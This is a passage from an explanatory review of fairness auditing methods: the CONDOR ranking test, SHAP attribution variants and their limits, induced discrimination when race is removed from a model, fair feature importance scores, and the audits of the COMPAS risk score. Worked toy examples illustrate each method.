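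The result in the cell marked as impossible can also occur. The proof assumes that a protected attribute that affects the ranking will be related to it overall, but opposite effects can cancel, as they did for the toy lender that favored high-debt applicants from group B. A ranking with the same pattern would belong in this cell, so an auditor who gets this result should look for offsetting biases rather than dismiss it as an error.

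### Results of the ranking audit

Ferrara and colleagues began with synthetic data on 1,000 people. They controlled how closely the task features were tied to the protected attributes and how much weight the ranking gave those attributes directly. CONDOR gave no evidence of direct influence when that weight was zero and usually gave a low *p*-value when it was positive, though some results were near the 0.05 threshold. They compared it with three older methods. Partial distance correlation rejected the null hypothesis almost everywhere, including where it was true. A kernel-based test also rejected true null hypotheses in some settings. A method based on conditional mutual information did about as well as CONDOR on the synthetic data but gave erratic results on real data.

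In the next experiment, the researchers used real people's features but made up the rankings. They predicted an outcome once from the task features and once from the protected attributes, then mixed the two predictions in varying proportions to produce the rankings. As a check, they also replaced the protected attributes with random noise, which could not have influenced the rankings. CONDOR correctly found no influence from the noise, while the kernel-based test and partial distance correlation reported one.

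The mixed rankings also show a limit on what the audit can detect. In data on 6,172 criminal defendants, every method returned "no influence" whenever the protected attributes had a weight below one half. Ferrara and colleagues count these results as correct because the influence was small. But they had built the rankings to use the protected attributes directly at any weight above zero. The weight may overstate the effect, since a prediction from race or sex alone may vary little from person to person. Even so, a ranking that passes this audit may still be influenced by protected attributes.

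Finally, Ferrara and colleagues ran the audit on five real datasets without adding any influence of their own. The audit classified most protected attributes as having no influence, but it classified race as having a direct influence in Adult, a dataset of census records on 48,842 people. The "ranking" in this experiment was the outcome recorded in each dataset, which for Adult is income. The result therefore means that race was related to income among people with similar recorded education, work and other features. It is not evidence about a hiring or lending algorithm, and we can't check whether the audit was right because nobody knows the true influence of race on these incomes.

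### How the choice of task features changes the verdict

Suppose that the company in *Griggs* ranks its employees for promotion by experience and diploma, and ignores race. If the auditor accepts both as task features, race does not help explain the ranking among employees with equal experience and the same diploma status, so the verdict is "indirect influence." A company whose diploma requirement was essential to the job would get the same verdict. If the auditor decides that the diploma requirement is unjustified and removes it from the list of task features, a racial gap remains among employees with equal experience. The verdict changes to "direct influence," even though the ranking is the same and still ignores race. "Direct influence" may therefore mean merely that race influenced the ranking through something the auditor did not allow.

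The opposite choice can make the audit useless. If the task features together reveal a person's race exactly, people with the same features all have the same race, so the null hypothesis is true whatever the company does. The company could rank people openly by race and still pass the conditional test. The overall test would still find a link, but the audit would report "indirect influence," as it would for a company with a justified requirement.

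An auditor who leaves out a relevant feature can wrongly accuse a company of discrimination. Suppose the company ranks people only by experience, which is relevant to the job, and its white employees have more of it. If the auditor has no data on experience, white employees will rank higher than Black employees with the same recorded features, and CONDOR will report a direct influence of race.

A missing feature can mislead an audit even if it is unrelated to race. Suppose a university ranks applicants by a test and an interview, talented applicants do better on both, and the auditor sees only the test scores. Talent is equally common among Black and white applicants, but the Black applicants have gone to worse schools, which lowers their scores. A Black applicant with the same score as a white one will then tend to be more talented, since talent made up for worse schooling, and will tend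 to do better in the interview and rank higher. The auditor finds a link between race and rank at equal test scores and calls it direct, although the university ignored race and the link was created by controlling for the scores.

An auditor with records of later performance could estimate how well each employee would do in the new job and control for that estimate, as Jung and colleagues do with the chance that a person has a weapon. The diploma would then count only as far as it predicts performance. But a company has these records only for the people it promoted. If it has never promoted anyone without a diploma, the auditor has no records for estimating how such a person would have done.

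## Loan models: what SHAP scores measure

An auditor who can query a model can find out which inputs it uses without outcome records. SHAP uses Shapley values to turn the results of such queries into a score for each input. The scores depend on a choice that is easy to miss, and even for the toy lender, different choices give two different sets of scores.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Imagine that the players join a team one at a time, in random order. A player's *Shapley value* is the average change in the team's winnings when that player joins. For player *j* in a game with *n* players, it is

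φ<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *v*(*S*) is what the players in the set *S* can win without the others, and |*S*| is the number of players in *S*. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *j*, and the fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the players in *S* join before *j*.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the model's inputs as the players. The "winnings" *v*(*S*) are now the model's average output when we know only the inputs in *S*. If we know nothing about an applicant, this is the average output for all applicants, and if we know everything, it is the applicant's own output. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets of inputs, so the software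 usually estimates the scores from a sample of these sets.

The formula does not specify how to handle the inputs outside *S*. The model needs a value for every input, so the auditor must fill in the rest with values from other people. She can draw them from all applicants, regardless of what she knows about this one, which is the *independent* version that researchers often call interventional. Or she can draw them only from applicants who match this one on the known inputs, which is the *conditional* version.

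The toy lender's model gives a high-debt applicant in group B a 0.30 chance of approval. The average for all applicants is 0.66, so this applicant's SHAP scores must add up to the difference, −0.36. The model's only input is debt, but the auditor can list group as a second input that the model ignores.

| What we know about the applicant | Average output, independent version | Average output, conditional version |
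|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| High debt | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Group B | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| High debt and group B | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two versions differ only in the row where all we know is that the applicant belongs to group B. The independent version fills in debt from the whole population, so the average stays at 0.66. The conditional version fills it in from group B, where high debt is more common, so the average falls to 0.54.

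With two inputs, each comes first in half of the orderings. In the independent version, adding debt lowers the average by 0.36 whether it comes first or second, so debt gets −0.36 and group gets 0. In the conditional version, adding debt lowers the average by 0.36 if it comes first and by 0.24 if it comes second, so debt gets the mean, −0.30. Adding group lowers the average by 0.12 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so group gets −0.06, even though the model never uses it.

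The conditional version assigns group membership a score of −0.06 for every member of group B and +0.06 for every member of group A. This 12-point difference is half of the lender's 24-point gap. The independent version attributes the whole gap to debt.

### Which version an auditor needs

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that only the independent version is right, and that researchers had confused conditioning on an input with intervening on it. SHAP's original justification called for conditional averages, and parts of the software used independent draws only to approximate them. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, which Janzing and colleagues think made it worse.

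Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on whether an analyst wants scores that are faithful to the model or to the relationships in the data. They tried both versions on credit risk and on a problem in biology, and a different version did better in each.

In an audit, the independent version shows whether the model uses the group entry, which is the narrow form of disparate treatment. The conditional version shows whether knowing someone's group changes the output we should expect, which is closer to disparate impact. Anyone who reads a SHAP report therefore needs to know which version produced it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, defines SHAP by its conditional version, while other fairness researchers use the independent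 one.

The conditional version is a poor measure of impact, however, because it depends on the other entries on the auditor's list. Suppose she adds a third entry that duplicates group, such as the religious holidays an applicant celebrates. The group entry and its duplicate now get −0.04 each, and debt gets −0.28. Religion's combined share has risen from 0.06 to 0.08, although neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

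A score of zero can mislead too. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model's only input takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and its output equals that input. The protected attribute is the square of the input, so it is either 1 or 4. The average output is zero in both groups, and the protected attribute's conditional score is zero for every person. But if a bank lent to everyone with an output above 1.5, it would approve half of the group whose attribute is 4 and nobody in the other.

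Mougan and colleagues therefore compare the scores of all the other inputs between groups. They train a second model to predict a person's group from these scores, and if it does better than chance, they conclude that the first model treats the groups differently. They prove that a model that fully passes this test also gives both groups the same distribution of outputs. The reverse isn't true, because two biases can cancel out in the outputs and still show up in the scores. But the test doesn't distinguish justified predictors from unjustified ones. The debt lender fails because low scores for debt are more common in group B, and the postcode lender fails in the same way.

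A third version uses a causal diagram. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for how changing one input may change others, and divides each input's effect into a direct and an indirect part. In the earlier diagram, changing the applicant's religion to that of group B lowers wages and raises the likely debt, so religion gets a score of −0.06, all of it indirect. For the postcode lender, changing the applicant's religion would not change the postcode, so religion gets zero. This version distinguishes these two cases, which the conditional version treats alike, but the auditor must already know the diagram.

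The auditor also has to decide which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that the same credit model can produce a probability, the logarithm of the odds, or a decision to accept or reject, and that the scores differ for each. Suppose a bank's model starts every applicant at a 50% chance of repaying and adds 30 points for a good income and 10 for low debt, and the bank lends to those with at least 85%. Half of the applicants have a good income, half have low debt, and the two are unrelated. For an applicant with both, income gets a score of 15 points and debt gets 5 when the auditor explains the probability. But the bank accepts only people who have both, so each input gets a score of 0.375 when she explains the decision. The paper recommends explaining whichever output the bank uses, which for loan applications is the decision.

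### Impossibility theorems

People also use SHAP scores to predict how a model would respond if an input changed. A rejected applicant may take a negative score for income as a sign that a higher income would help, and an auditor may take a score near zero as a sign that an input does not matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is reliable.

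In a model with one input, such as income, the SHAP score is the applicant's output minus the average output. If the applicant's output is 0.7 and the average is 0.5, income gets a score of +0.2, whether a higher income would raise or lower the output. If the applicant's output equals the average, income gets a score of zero, even though it is the model's only input.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, provided the method meets two conditions. The scores must be *complete*, meaning they add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. They must also be *linear*: if the model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

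There are also conditions on the input and the model. The input must be able to take many values around the applicant's own, and some of the reference data must lie outside the range the auditor is asking about. The model must come from a class flexible enough to combine any behavior inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behavior outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not, and their scores do reveal how the model responds.

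Suppose, then, that an auditor wants to use the score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with income near a certain applicant. Her test has a *specificity*, the chance that she says "rises" when that is true, and a *sensitivity*, the chance that she says "falls" when that is true. Both refer to the model on which her test does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

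The proof takes one model whose output rises near the applicant and another whose output falls, then changes both far from the applicant until they have the same SHAP score. Someone who sees only that score can't tell the models apart, so a coin toss, which is right half the time for each, does equally well.

The worst case in the proof may be rare in networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They moved one input at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range to see how each network responded, then tried to predict the responses from the scores. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case being explained sometimes did much better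 on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

Inputs in credit data are often correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that if even one group of inputs is correlated, individual scores cannot represent some very simple functions. It proposes giving a single score to a group of inputs instead. A lender could give one score to all the inputs about an applicant's debts, but that score would not show which of them carried information about race.

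Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To test whether an input matters near a given applicant, the auditor tries random values close to the applicant's own and checks whether the output changes by more than some threshold. Suppose she varies the input by up to 5%, looks for a change of more than 1% in the output, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, each query has at least a 40% chance of finding an effect if there is one, so five queries find it more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs she varies together, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs.

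For a yes-or-no attribute, the direct approach takes only one extra query per applicant. It can also correct a misleading score. One earlier version of the toy lender approves 90% of low-debt applicants in both groups, but 70% of high-debt applicants in group B and 30% in group A. A low-debt applicant in group B gets an independent score of +0.02 for group because the model favors group B on average, even though switching that applicant's group doesn't change the model's output.

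### The people in the reference data

SHAP compares an applicant with a reference set of applicants, so the auditor's choice of reference set affects the result. For the high-debt applicant at the toy lender, debt gets a score of −0.36 when the reference set is all applicants, −0.48 when it is only group A, and −0.24 when it is only group B. If the bank supplies a file of only high-debt applicants as the reference set, debt gets a score of zero.

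Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, raise this problem for auditors who can only query a model. In their simulation of 2,000 job seekers, 63% of one gender applied for a job but only 23% of the other did, so the applicants did not represent the whole population. The chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell for the other. Hansen and Loftus used partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one input changes. When a model's only input was experience, its plot could not show anything about gender, although gender affected experience. A plot that averages over both genders can also hide opposite effects of age. They left SHAP to future work, but the toy lender's scores show that SHAP also depends on the reference data.

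An explanation can also be more accurate for some groups than for others. Some methods explain a complicated model by fitting a simpler one that imitates it, either for cases similar to one applicant's or for all applicants. The *fidelity* of the explanation is how often the two models agree. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity separately by sex or race in four datasets on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending.

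LIME, which fits a linear model around each person, had the largest gaps. When it was used to explain a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For a network that predicted income, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. Methods that use a single model to imitate the whole original model had smaller gaps, of up to 13.5 points from the average. Gaps were usually small when the model being explained was simple. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest.

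SHAP had no gaps when it scored every input, but only because the scores then add up to the model's output by construction, which makes the explanation agree with the model for everyone. The impossibility theorems still apply to these scores. When Balagopalan and colleagues used only some of the inputs, as people often do to keep an explanation short, gaps appeared for SHAP too.

These gaps matter to an auditor who studies the imitation in place of the model. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap between groups in the imitation differs from the gap in the model by exactly the difference between the imitation's average errors for the two groups. If an imitation of the toy lender gets the approval rate right for group A but is 10 percentage points too high for group B, it will show a gap of 14 points instead of the true 24. Training the imitation to do better on the cases it gets wrong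 narrowed the fidelity gaps for LIME on three of the four datasets but did not eliminate them. The gaps nearly disappeared in the intensive care data when the researchers kept only inputs that revealed almost nothing about sex.

The supplier of a discriminatory model can also manipulate its explanations to hide the discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that no after-the-fact explanation from outside the model can certify that it reasons about all groups in the same way. They argue that this depends on what would happen if the protected attribute changed, which data cannot show without causal assumptions. An auditor who can edit the inputs has an easier task if she only wants to know whether the model uses a particular entry.

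### A score is not an effect in the world

A correct account of how a model responds to an input does not describe how people respond to it. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using 10,000 simulated customers of a software company. They trained a model to predict who would renew a subscription and compared its SHAP scores with the true effects, which they knew because they had written the simulation.

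According to the scores, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and those with larger discounts were less likely to. These patterns were useful for prediction because customers who needed the product reported more bugs and also renewed more often, while the sales staff gave discounts to people who seemed likely to leave. But reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, encountering one had a negative effect, and a discount had a small positive effect. The customer's need for the product was a confounder missing from the model's data.

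Advertising also got a positive score despite having no effect, but for a different reason. The company spent more on customers who used the product often or had recently upgraded, and both of these were inputs to the model. The trained model relied more on advertising, which summarized several causes, than on the causes themselves. Dillon and colleagues got the right answer with a method that first removes everything the other variables can predict about advertising and renewal, then compares what is left. The same correction is impossible for bug reports without data on how much customers need the product.

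A score of −0.36 for debt means that the model rates people with high debt lower. It does not mean that paying off the debt would make them more likely to repay the next loan. Similarly, even if religion has a score of zero, it can still influence who gets a loan by affecting their wages and debt.

### When another input takes over

A bank that finds a high score for race might simply delete race from the data and train the model again. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show how this can replace one kind of discrimination with another. In their example, loan officers have set interest rates by the rule

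*y* = *b* − *x*<sub>1</sub> − *z*,

where *b* is a base rate, *x*<sub>1</sub> is the applicant's relative salary, and *z* is race, which is positive for white applicants and negative for others. The bank also has a number for each applicant's zip code, *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is higher in wealthier neighborhoods. The loan officers never used it. Assume that all the variables have an average of zero and the same spread, that salary is unrelated to both race and zip code, and that zip code and race have a correlation of *r*.

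A model that learns from the officers' decisions with all three inputs recovers their rule exactly. If the bank removes *z* first, the training algorithm still has to account for differences in interest rates that came from race. Its best estimate of *z* is now *r* times *x*<sub>2</sub>, so it learns

*y* = *b* − *x*<sub>1</sub> − *r x*<sub>2</sub>.

Zip code had no influence on the original decisions, but now its influence is proportional to its correlation with race. Grabowicz and colleagues call this *induced discrimination*, and it results in redlining that nobody intended.

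For example, let *z* be 1 for white applicants and −1 for the others, with equal numbers of each, and let *r* be 0.5. The officers charged white applicants 2 points less. In the new model, *x*<sub>2</sub> averages 0.5 for white applicants and −0.5 for the others, and the model multiplies it by 0.5, so the gap is half a point. Deleting race removed three quarters of the gap. The remaining gap depends on where people live, and a white applicant in a poor neighborhood pays more than before.

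A SHAP audit of the new model would show that it uses zip code and would give no score to race, which is no longer an input. The audit could produce the same scores for a bank that uses zip code because zip code predicts repayment. To distinguish these cases, Grabowicz and colleagues compare each input's influence with its influence in a model that includes race. If the influence of zip code rises from zero to *r* when race is removed, zip code is acting as a proxy for race. This method resembles training a model twice to test for a proxy, and it depends on the quality of the model that includes race.

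Their remedy is to keep race during training and remove it afterwards. The bank trains the full model, then calculates each applicant's output for every possible race and averages the results, with each race weighted by its share of the population:

*ŷ*(*x*) = average over *z*′ of *y*(*x*, *z*′).

In the example this gives *b* − *x*<sub>1</sub>, since the average of *z* is zero. The model no longer uses race, gives salary the same weight as before, and still leaves out zip code. The bank needs data on race only to train the model. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of models, this averaging preserves the combined SHAP influence of the remaining inputs.

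The method removes the direct use of race but does not try to equalize outcomes. If it were applied to the version of the toy lender that favors high-debt applicants from group B, the lender would approve 50% of high-debt applicants in both groups. The overall approval rates, which had been equal, would become 82% for group A and 66% for group B. That gap is appropriate if the lender is justified in using debt, but otherwise the method has made the outcomes less fair.

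An input such as salary may itself result from discrimination. Suppose salary is the sum of a person's skills and *z*, because employers pay white workers more. The bank should apply the method twice, first to a model of salary and then to its own interest rates, so that only skills determine the rate. A bank that skips the first step, by mistake or on purpose, can claim to have removed race from its model while still passing on the employers' bias.

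### Results of the remedy

Grabowicz and colleagues compared the method with several well-known ways of making models fairer. In one set of simulated data, race directly influenced the decisions. As the correlation between race and another input rose, a model that left out race relied more and more on that input, while their method kept the input's influence steady. Their method also produced smaller gaps between groups than dropping race did.

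In a second set, the decisions depended only on an input that was correlated with race, and not on race itself or the first input. Methods that force equal outcomes began to use the irrelevant first input because it helped them satisfy the constraint. Other methods used race directly to offset a difference that may have been legitimate. The averaging method was more accurate than those that used race.

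The researchers then tested their method on three real datasets, covering reoffending, German credit, and income. They exaggerated the racial bias in the reoffending data by deleting 500 records of Black defendants who had not reoffended, to make the effect easier to see. Their method removed the influence of the protected attribute and preserved the influence of the two inputs most closely correlated with it. Most competing methods left smaller gaps between groups, but they either used the protected attribute or changed how much the correlated inputs mattered, and some were much less accurate.

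These experiments used only simple logistic models, and the method assumes that no important confounder is missing from the data. Success was also measured partly by SHAP influence, which the method is designed to preserve. The gaps and accuracy figures are more independent evidence, and by those measures the method clearly makes outcomes less equal. A lender would have to justify the inputs that produce the remaining gap.

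### Scores for unfairness itself

Ordinary SHAP scores explain one person's output, while an auditor usually starts from a gap between groups. Two methods from 2026 divide that gap among the inputs directly. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies the Shapley value in two stages. The first measures each group's contribution to an overall figure, such as the approval rate or the share of qualified people whom the model approves. The second divides each group's contribution among the inputs. Subtracting one group's result from the other's gives a positive or negative score for each input, and the scores add up to the gap.

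The separate results for each group help a bank decide what to change. Suppose income raises the approval rates of both men and women, but men's more. Reducing its role would narrow the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status instead helps men and hurts women, reducing its role would narrow the gap by raising women's rate and lowering men's. The two inputs could have the same unfairness score, but a regulator who did not want to harm women would prefer reducing the role of marital status.

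Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also provide a statistical test of whether an input contributes equally to both groups. Because the Shapley value can give weight to irrelevant inputs, they calculate it along with four related values and take a majority vote. In census data on income, most of the five values showed that age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women and that marital status disadvantaged men. The test's results were consistent with those from repeatedly resampling the data, and the test took less time.

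Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, instead retrain the model without an input and score that input by how much the model's unfairness changes. In a variant, they keep the input but shuffle its values among people before retraining. Retraining for every input is slow, so they train 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the inputs, and compare the models that lack the input with the average of all 2,000.

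In simulated data with ten inputs, both variants correctly attributed the unfairness to the two inputs that the researchers had tied to the protected attribute. In the census data, the entry for being a husband increased unfairness between men and women the most, which is unsurprising because it nearly reveals a person's sex. In the German credit data, the length and size of the loan improved accuracy without increasing unfairness. The German credit model was also fairer overall, scoring 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.85 for the census model.

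The first method divides up the gap in the existing model, while the second estimates how the gap would change if the bank stopped using an input. Their results differ when inputs are correlated. If a bank holds two nearly identical records of debt, removing either one and retraining barely changes the gap, because the retrained model uses the other one instead. The second method therefore gives both records scores near zero, although together they may account for the whole gap. Little and colleagues note that shuffling has the same problem and suggest shuffling correlated inputs together when the auditor knows which ones they are.

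Both methods showed that weekly working hours contributed to the gap between men and women in the census data, and Little and colleagues found that hours were also important for accuracy. A lender could therefore defend using hours because they improve prediction, but an auditor would still have to decide whether they are an acceptable factor, like debt, or an unacceptable one, like postcode.

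## COMPAS: one risk score audited both ways

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that American judges and parole boards consult when deciding whom to release. Northpointe, now called equivant, sells it. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail. The software combines their answers with their criminal records to produce a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing a new crime within two years, and a separate score for violent crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, noted in 2016 that the questions cover topics such as whether a parent has been to prison, but not race.

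Northpointe keeps the formula secret, so outsiders could not make up a defendant and see what score came back. But ProPublica used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, then matched them with public criminal records to see who was arrested again. Every audit of COMPAS described below relies on the resulting file. It contains the scores, some of the inputs and records of later arrests, but not the defendants' answers about work, education and drugs.

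Jails still use COMPAS. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) tests its predictions of misconduct in a New Mexico jail. Researchers also still test new methods on ProPublica's file, including CONDOR, the ranking audit, whose experiments used 6,172 defendants from it.

### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica began with statistical control. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses a logistic regression to estimate the odds that a defendant got a medium or high score instead of a low one. The regression controls for sex, age in three bands, number of prior offenses, whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanor, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

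The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, so their odds of a higher score were 1.6 times those of white defendants with the same recorded traits. ProPublica reported this as "45 percent more likely." That figure fits one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 who is charged with a felony, has no prior offenses and does not reoffend. His predicted chance of a higher score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. With five prior offenses, the chances are 45% and 57%, a relative increase of only about a quarter.

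In the regression, defendants under 25 were also 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a higher score. Women were 19% more likely than men to get one, although women reoffended less.

Northpointe told ProPublica that the COMPAS formula includes education and employment, which the regression leaves out. If Black defendants in Broward County were more often out of work, the race coefficient would pick up the effect of unemployment, which a defender of COMPAS would call omitted-variable bias. But one COMPAS question is about how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage, and an auditor who thinks a court should not consider the answer would be wrong to control for it.

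The company also disputes the claim, made by ProPublica and others, that the scores come from 137 questions. In reply to a 2018 article, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of these questions record a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

### The dispute over error rates

ProPublica's best-known finding came from comparing error rates, not from the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

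*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) recounts that Northpointe rejected the charge of bias by appealing to a different definition of fairness. The company's standard, predictive parity, requires that Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffend at the same rate. COMPAS roughly met this standard in ProPublica's own figures, where 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that COMPAS was biased.

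Both sets of figures can be correct because the two groups had different rates of recorded reoffending, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Suppose that everyone has either a 60% or a 20% chance of a new arrest, and that a perfectly accurate score labels those with a 60% chance high risk. Half of group A and a fifth of group B get this label, and it means a 60% chance in both groups. But of 100 people in group A, 60 are not arrested again, and 20 of those 60 (33%) were labeled high risk. In group B, 8 of the 72 who are not arrested again (11%) were labeled high risk. The opposite error, a low-risk label for someone who is arrested again, happens to 25% of those arrested again in group A and 57% in group B.

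ProPublica's regression can have the same problem. It controls for whether a person reoffended, but a single outcome is a noisy measure of risk. In the example, a regression that controlled only for new arrests would find higher scores for group A, even though the score is accurate for everyone. Age and prior offenses account for some of the remaining differences in risk, but probably not all. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem in their police study by controlling for estimated risk instead of the outcome.

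Rudin and colleagues make a similar point with a simple rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger. The median age at assessment is 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The rule therefore wrongly flags Black defendants more often and wrongly clears white defendants more often, each by about 10 percentage points. The gaps for COMPAS were about 20 points, so age alone would not explain them. But Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple model of age and prior offenses had gaps as large as those of COMPAS.

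### Are prior arrests a fair control?

ProPublica compared defendants with equal numbers of prior offenses, but those numbers depend on what the police noticed as well as what the defendants did. Suppose the police make an arrest for one in four offenses by members of group A and one in two by members of group B. Someone from group A with two prior arrests has typically committed eight offenses, and someone from group B only four. A score that rates the two the same is too harsh on the person from group B, but a regression that controls for prior arrests will find no gap. This is included-variable bias, and if policing in Broward County followed such a pattern, ProPublica's coefficient would understate the disparity.

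An auditor cannot tell from the file whether it did, because the file's measure of reoffending also comes from arrests, and closer policing of one group would inflate both its prior arrests and its new ones. Canadian researchers raised this possibility in a 2013 study of another risk score, which ProPublica mentions. The auditor would need a measure of crime that does not depend on the police, such as anonymous surveys about people's own offenses.

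Rudin and colleagues warn that a score without criminal history would predict less well and might lead courts to release dangerous people. They doubt that any useful predictors would remain if age were removed too, and the decision would then go back to judges, whose reasoning is also opaque. A court could accept this argument for using prior arrests and still want to know how much of the racial gap comes from them. To find out, the auditor would have to compare the gap with and without controlling for prior arrests.

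### Two models side by side

Other researchers tried to find out what the score itself depends on. Since they could not query COMPAS, they trained models to imitate it. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained one model to predict the COMPAS score and a second to predict actual reoffending, using the same people and the same features. Both models have the form

*h*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *h<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) + Σ *h<sub>ij</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>j</sub>*),

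where each *h<sub>i</sub>* is a curve that shows how much one feature adds to the prediction, and each *h<sub>ij</sub>* does the same for a pair of features. For a logistic model, the sum gives the log-odds.

Because the contributions add up, an auditor can put the two models on a common scale and subtract one curve from the other. If the difference is positive at age 30, the score assigns 30-year-olds more risk than their record of reoffending supports. To tell real differences from noise, Tan and colleagues trained both models on many random splits of the data and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the variation.

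They first tried the method on scores whose inputs they knew. One was a simple rule for predicting whether a stopped pedestrian has a weapon. It gave weights of 3, 1 and 1 to three circumstances of the stop, and the imitation recovered all three. Another was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police said they used eight of the 16 features in the data, and the imitation gave almost no weight to the other eight, including race and sex.

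The model imitating COMPAS and the model of actual outcomes showed similar effects for the number of prior offenses and for age between 20 and 70. But the imitation gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while in the outcome data they had the highest. Relative to the outcomes, COMPAS overstated the risk of women and Black defendants and understated the risk of men and white defendants.

An earlier version of the study, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, treated each comparison as a test of the "no bias" hypothesis and called COMPAS biased where the curves differed. The final version says only that the score and the outcomes disagree, and cautions that past discrimination may have affected the outcomes too.

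The imitation was also inaccurate. Its typical error was about 2 points on the ten-point scale. Since the scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, it explained only about half of their variation. A more complex model did no better, and adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so the main problem was probably missing features.

Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether COMPAS uses a feature that predicts reoffending but is missing from the data. If it does, the model that predicts COMPAS scores and the model that predicts reoffending should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other scores they studied.

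COMPAS does not ask about race, so the race curve in the imitation must represent something else, such as answers about work and education. If these unrecorded traits raised the score only as much as they raised the chance of a new arrest, the race curve would match the outcome curve. The curves differ, which suggests that these traits raise Black defendants' scores by more than that.

### Reconstructing the formula

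Rudin and colleagues objected to imitating COMPAS with so many features missing. If age is correlated with unrecorded answers, for example, the imitation will attribute their effect to age. The researchers instead tried to isolate one part of the formula at a time, starting from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. According to the guide, the violence score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and history of breaking the terms of supervision. Only the two ages can lower the score.

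Among 30-year-olds, those with the lowest scores should be people who were first arrested at 30 and have nothing else that raises the score, so their scores reflect age alone. The lowest score at each age therefore shows how the formula uses age, even though most of the questionnaire is missing. The method requires that the parts of the formula add up and that the data include such a low-risk person at nearly every age. Rudin and colleagues could check the second condition for criminal history but not for work, education or drugs.

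These lowest scores formed a curve, not the straight line they would form if the equation in the guide were exact. Each year of age lowers the general score, before the software converts it to the ten-point scale, by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. Northpointe later called it a mistake to read the guide's equation as the exact calculation.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the effect of age from the score and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history. The predictions were surprisingly bad, even with flexible machine-learning methods, so they concluded that COMPAS seems to depend only weakly on criminal history. They list other explanations, including errors in their data. But if they are right, the score may depend heavily on questionnaire answers that reflect poverty.

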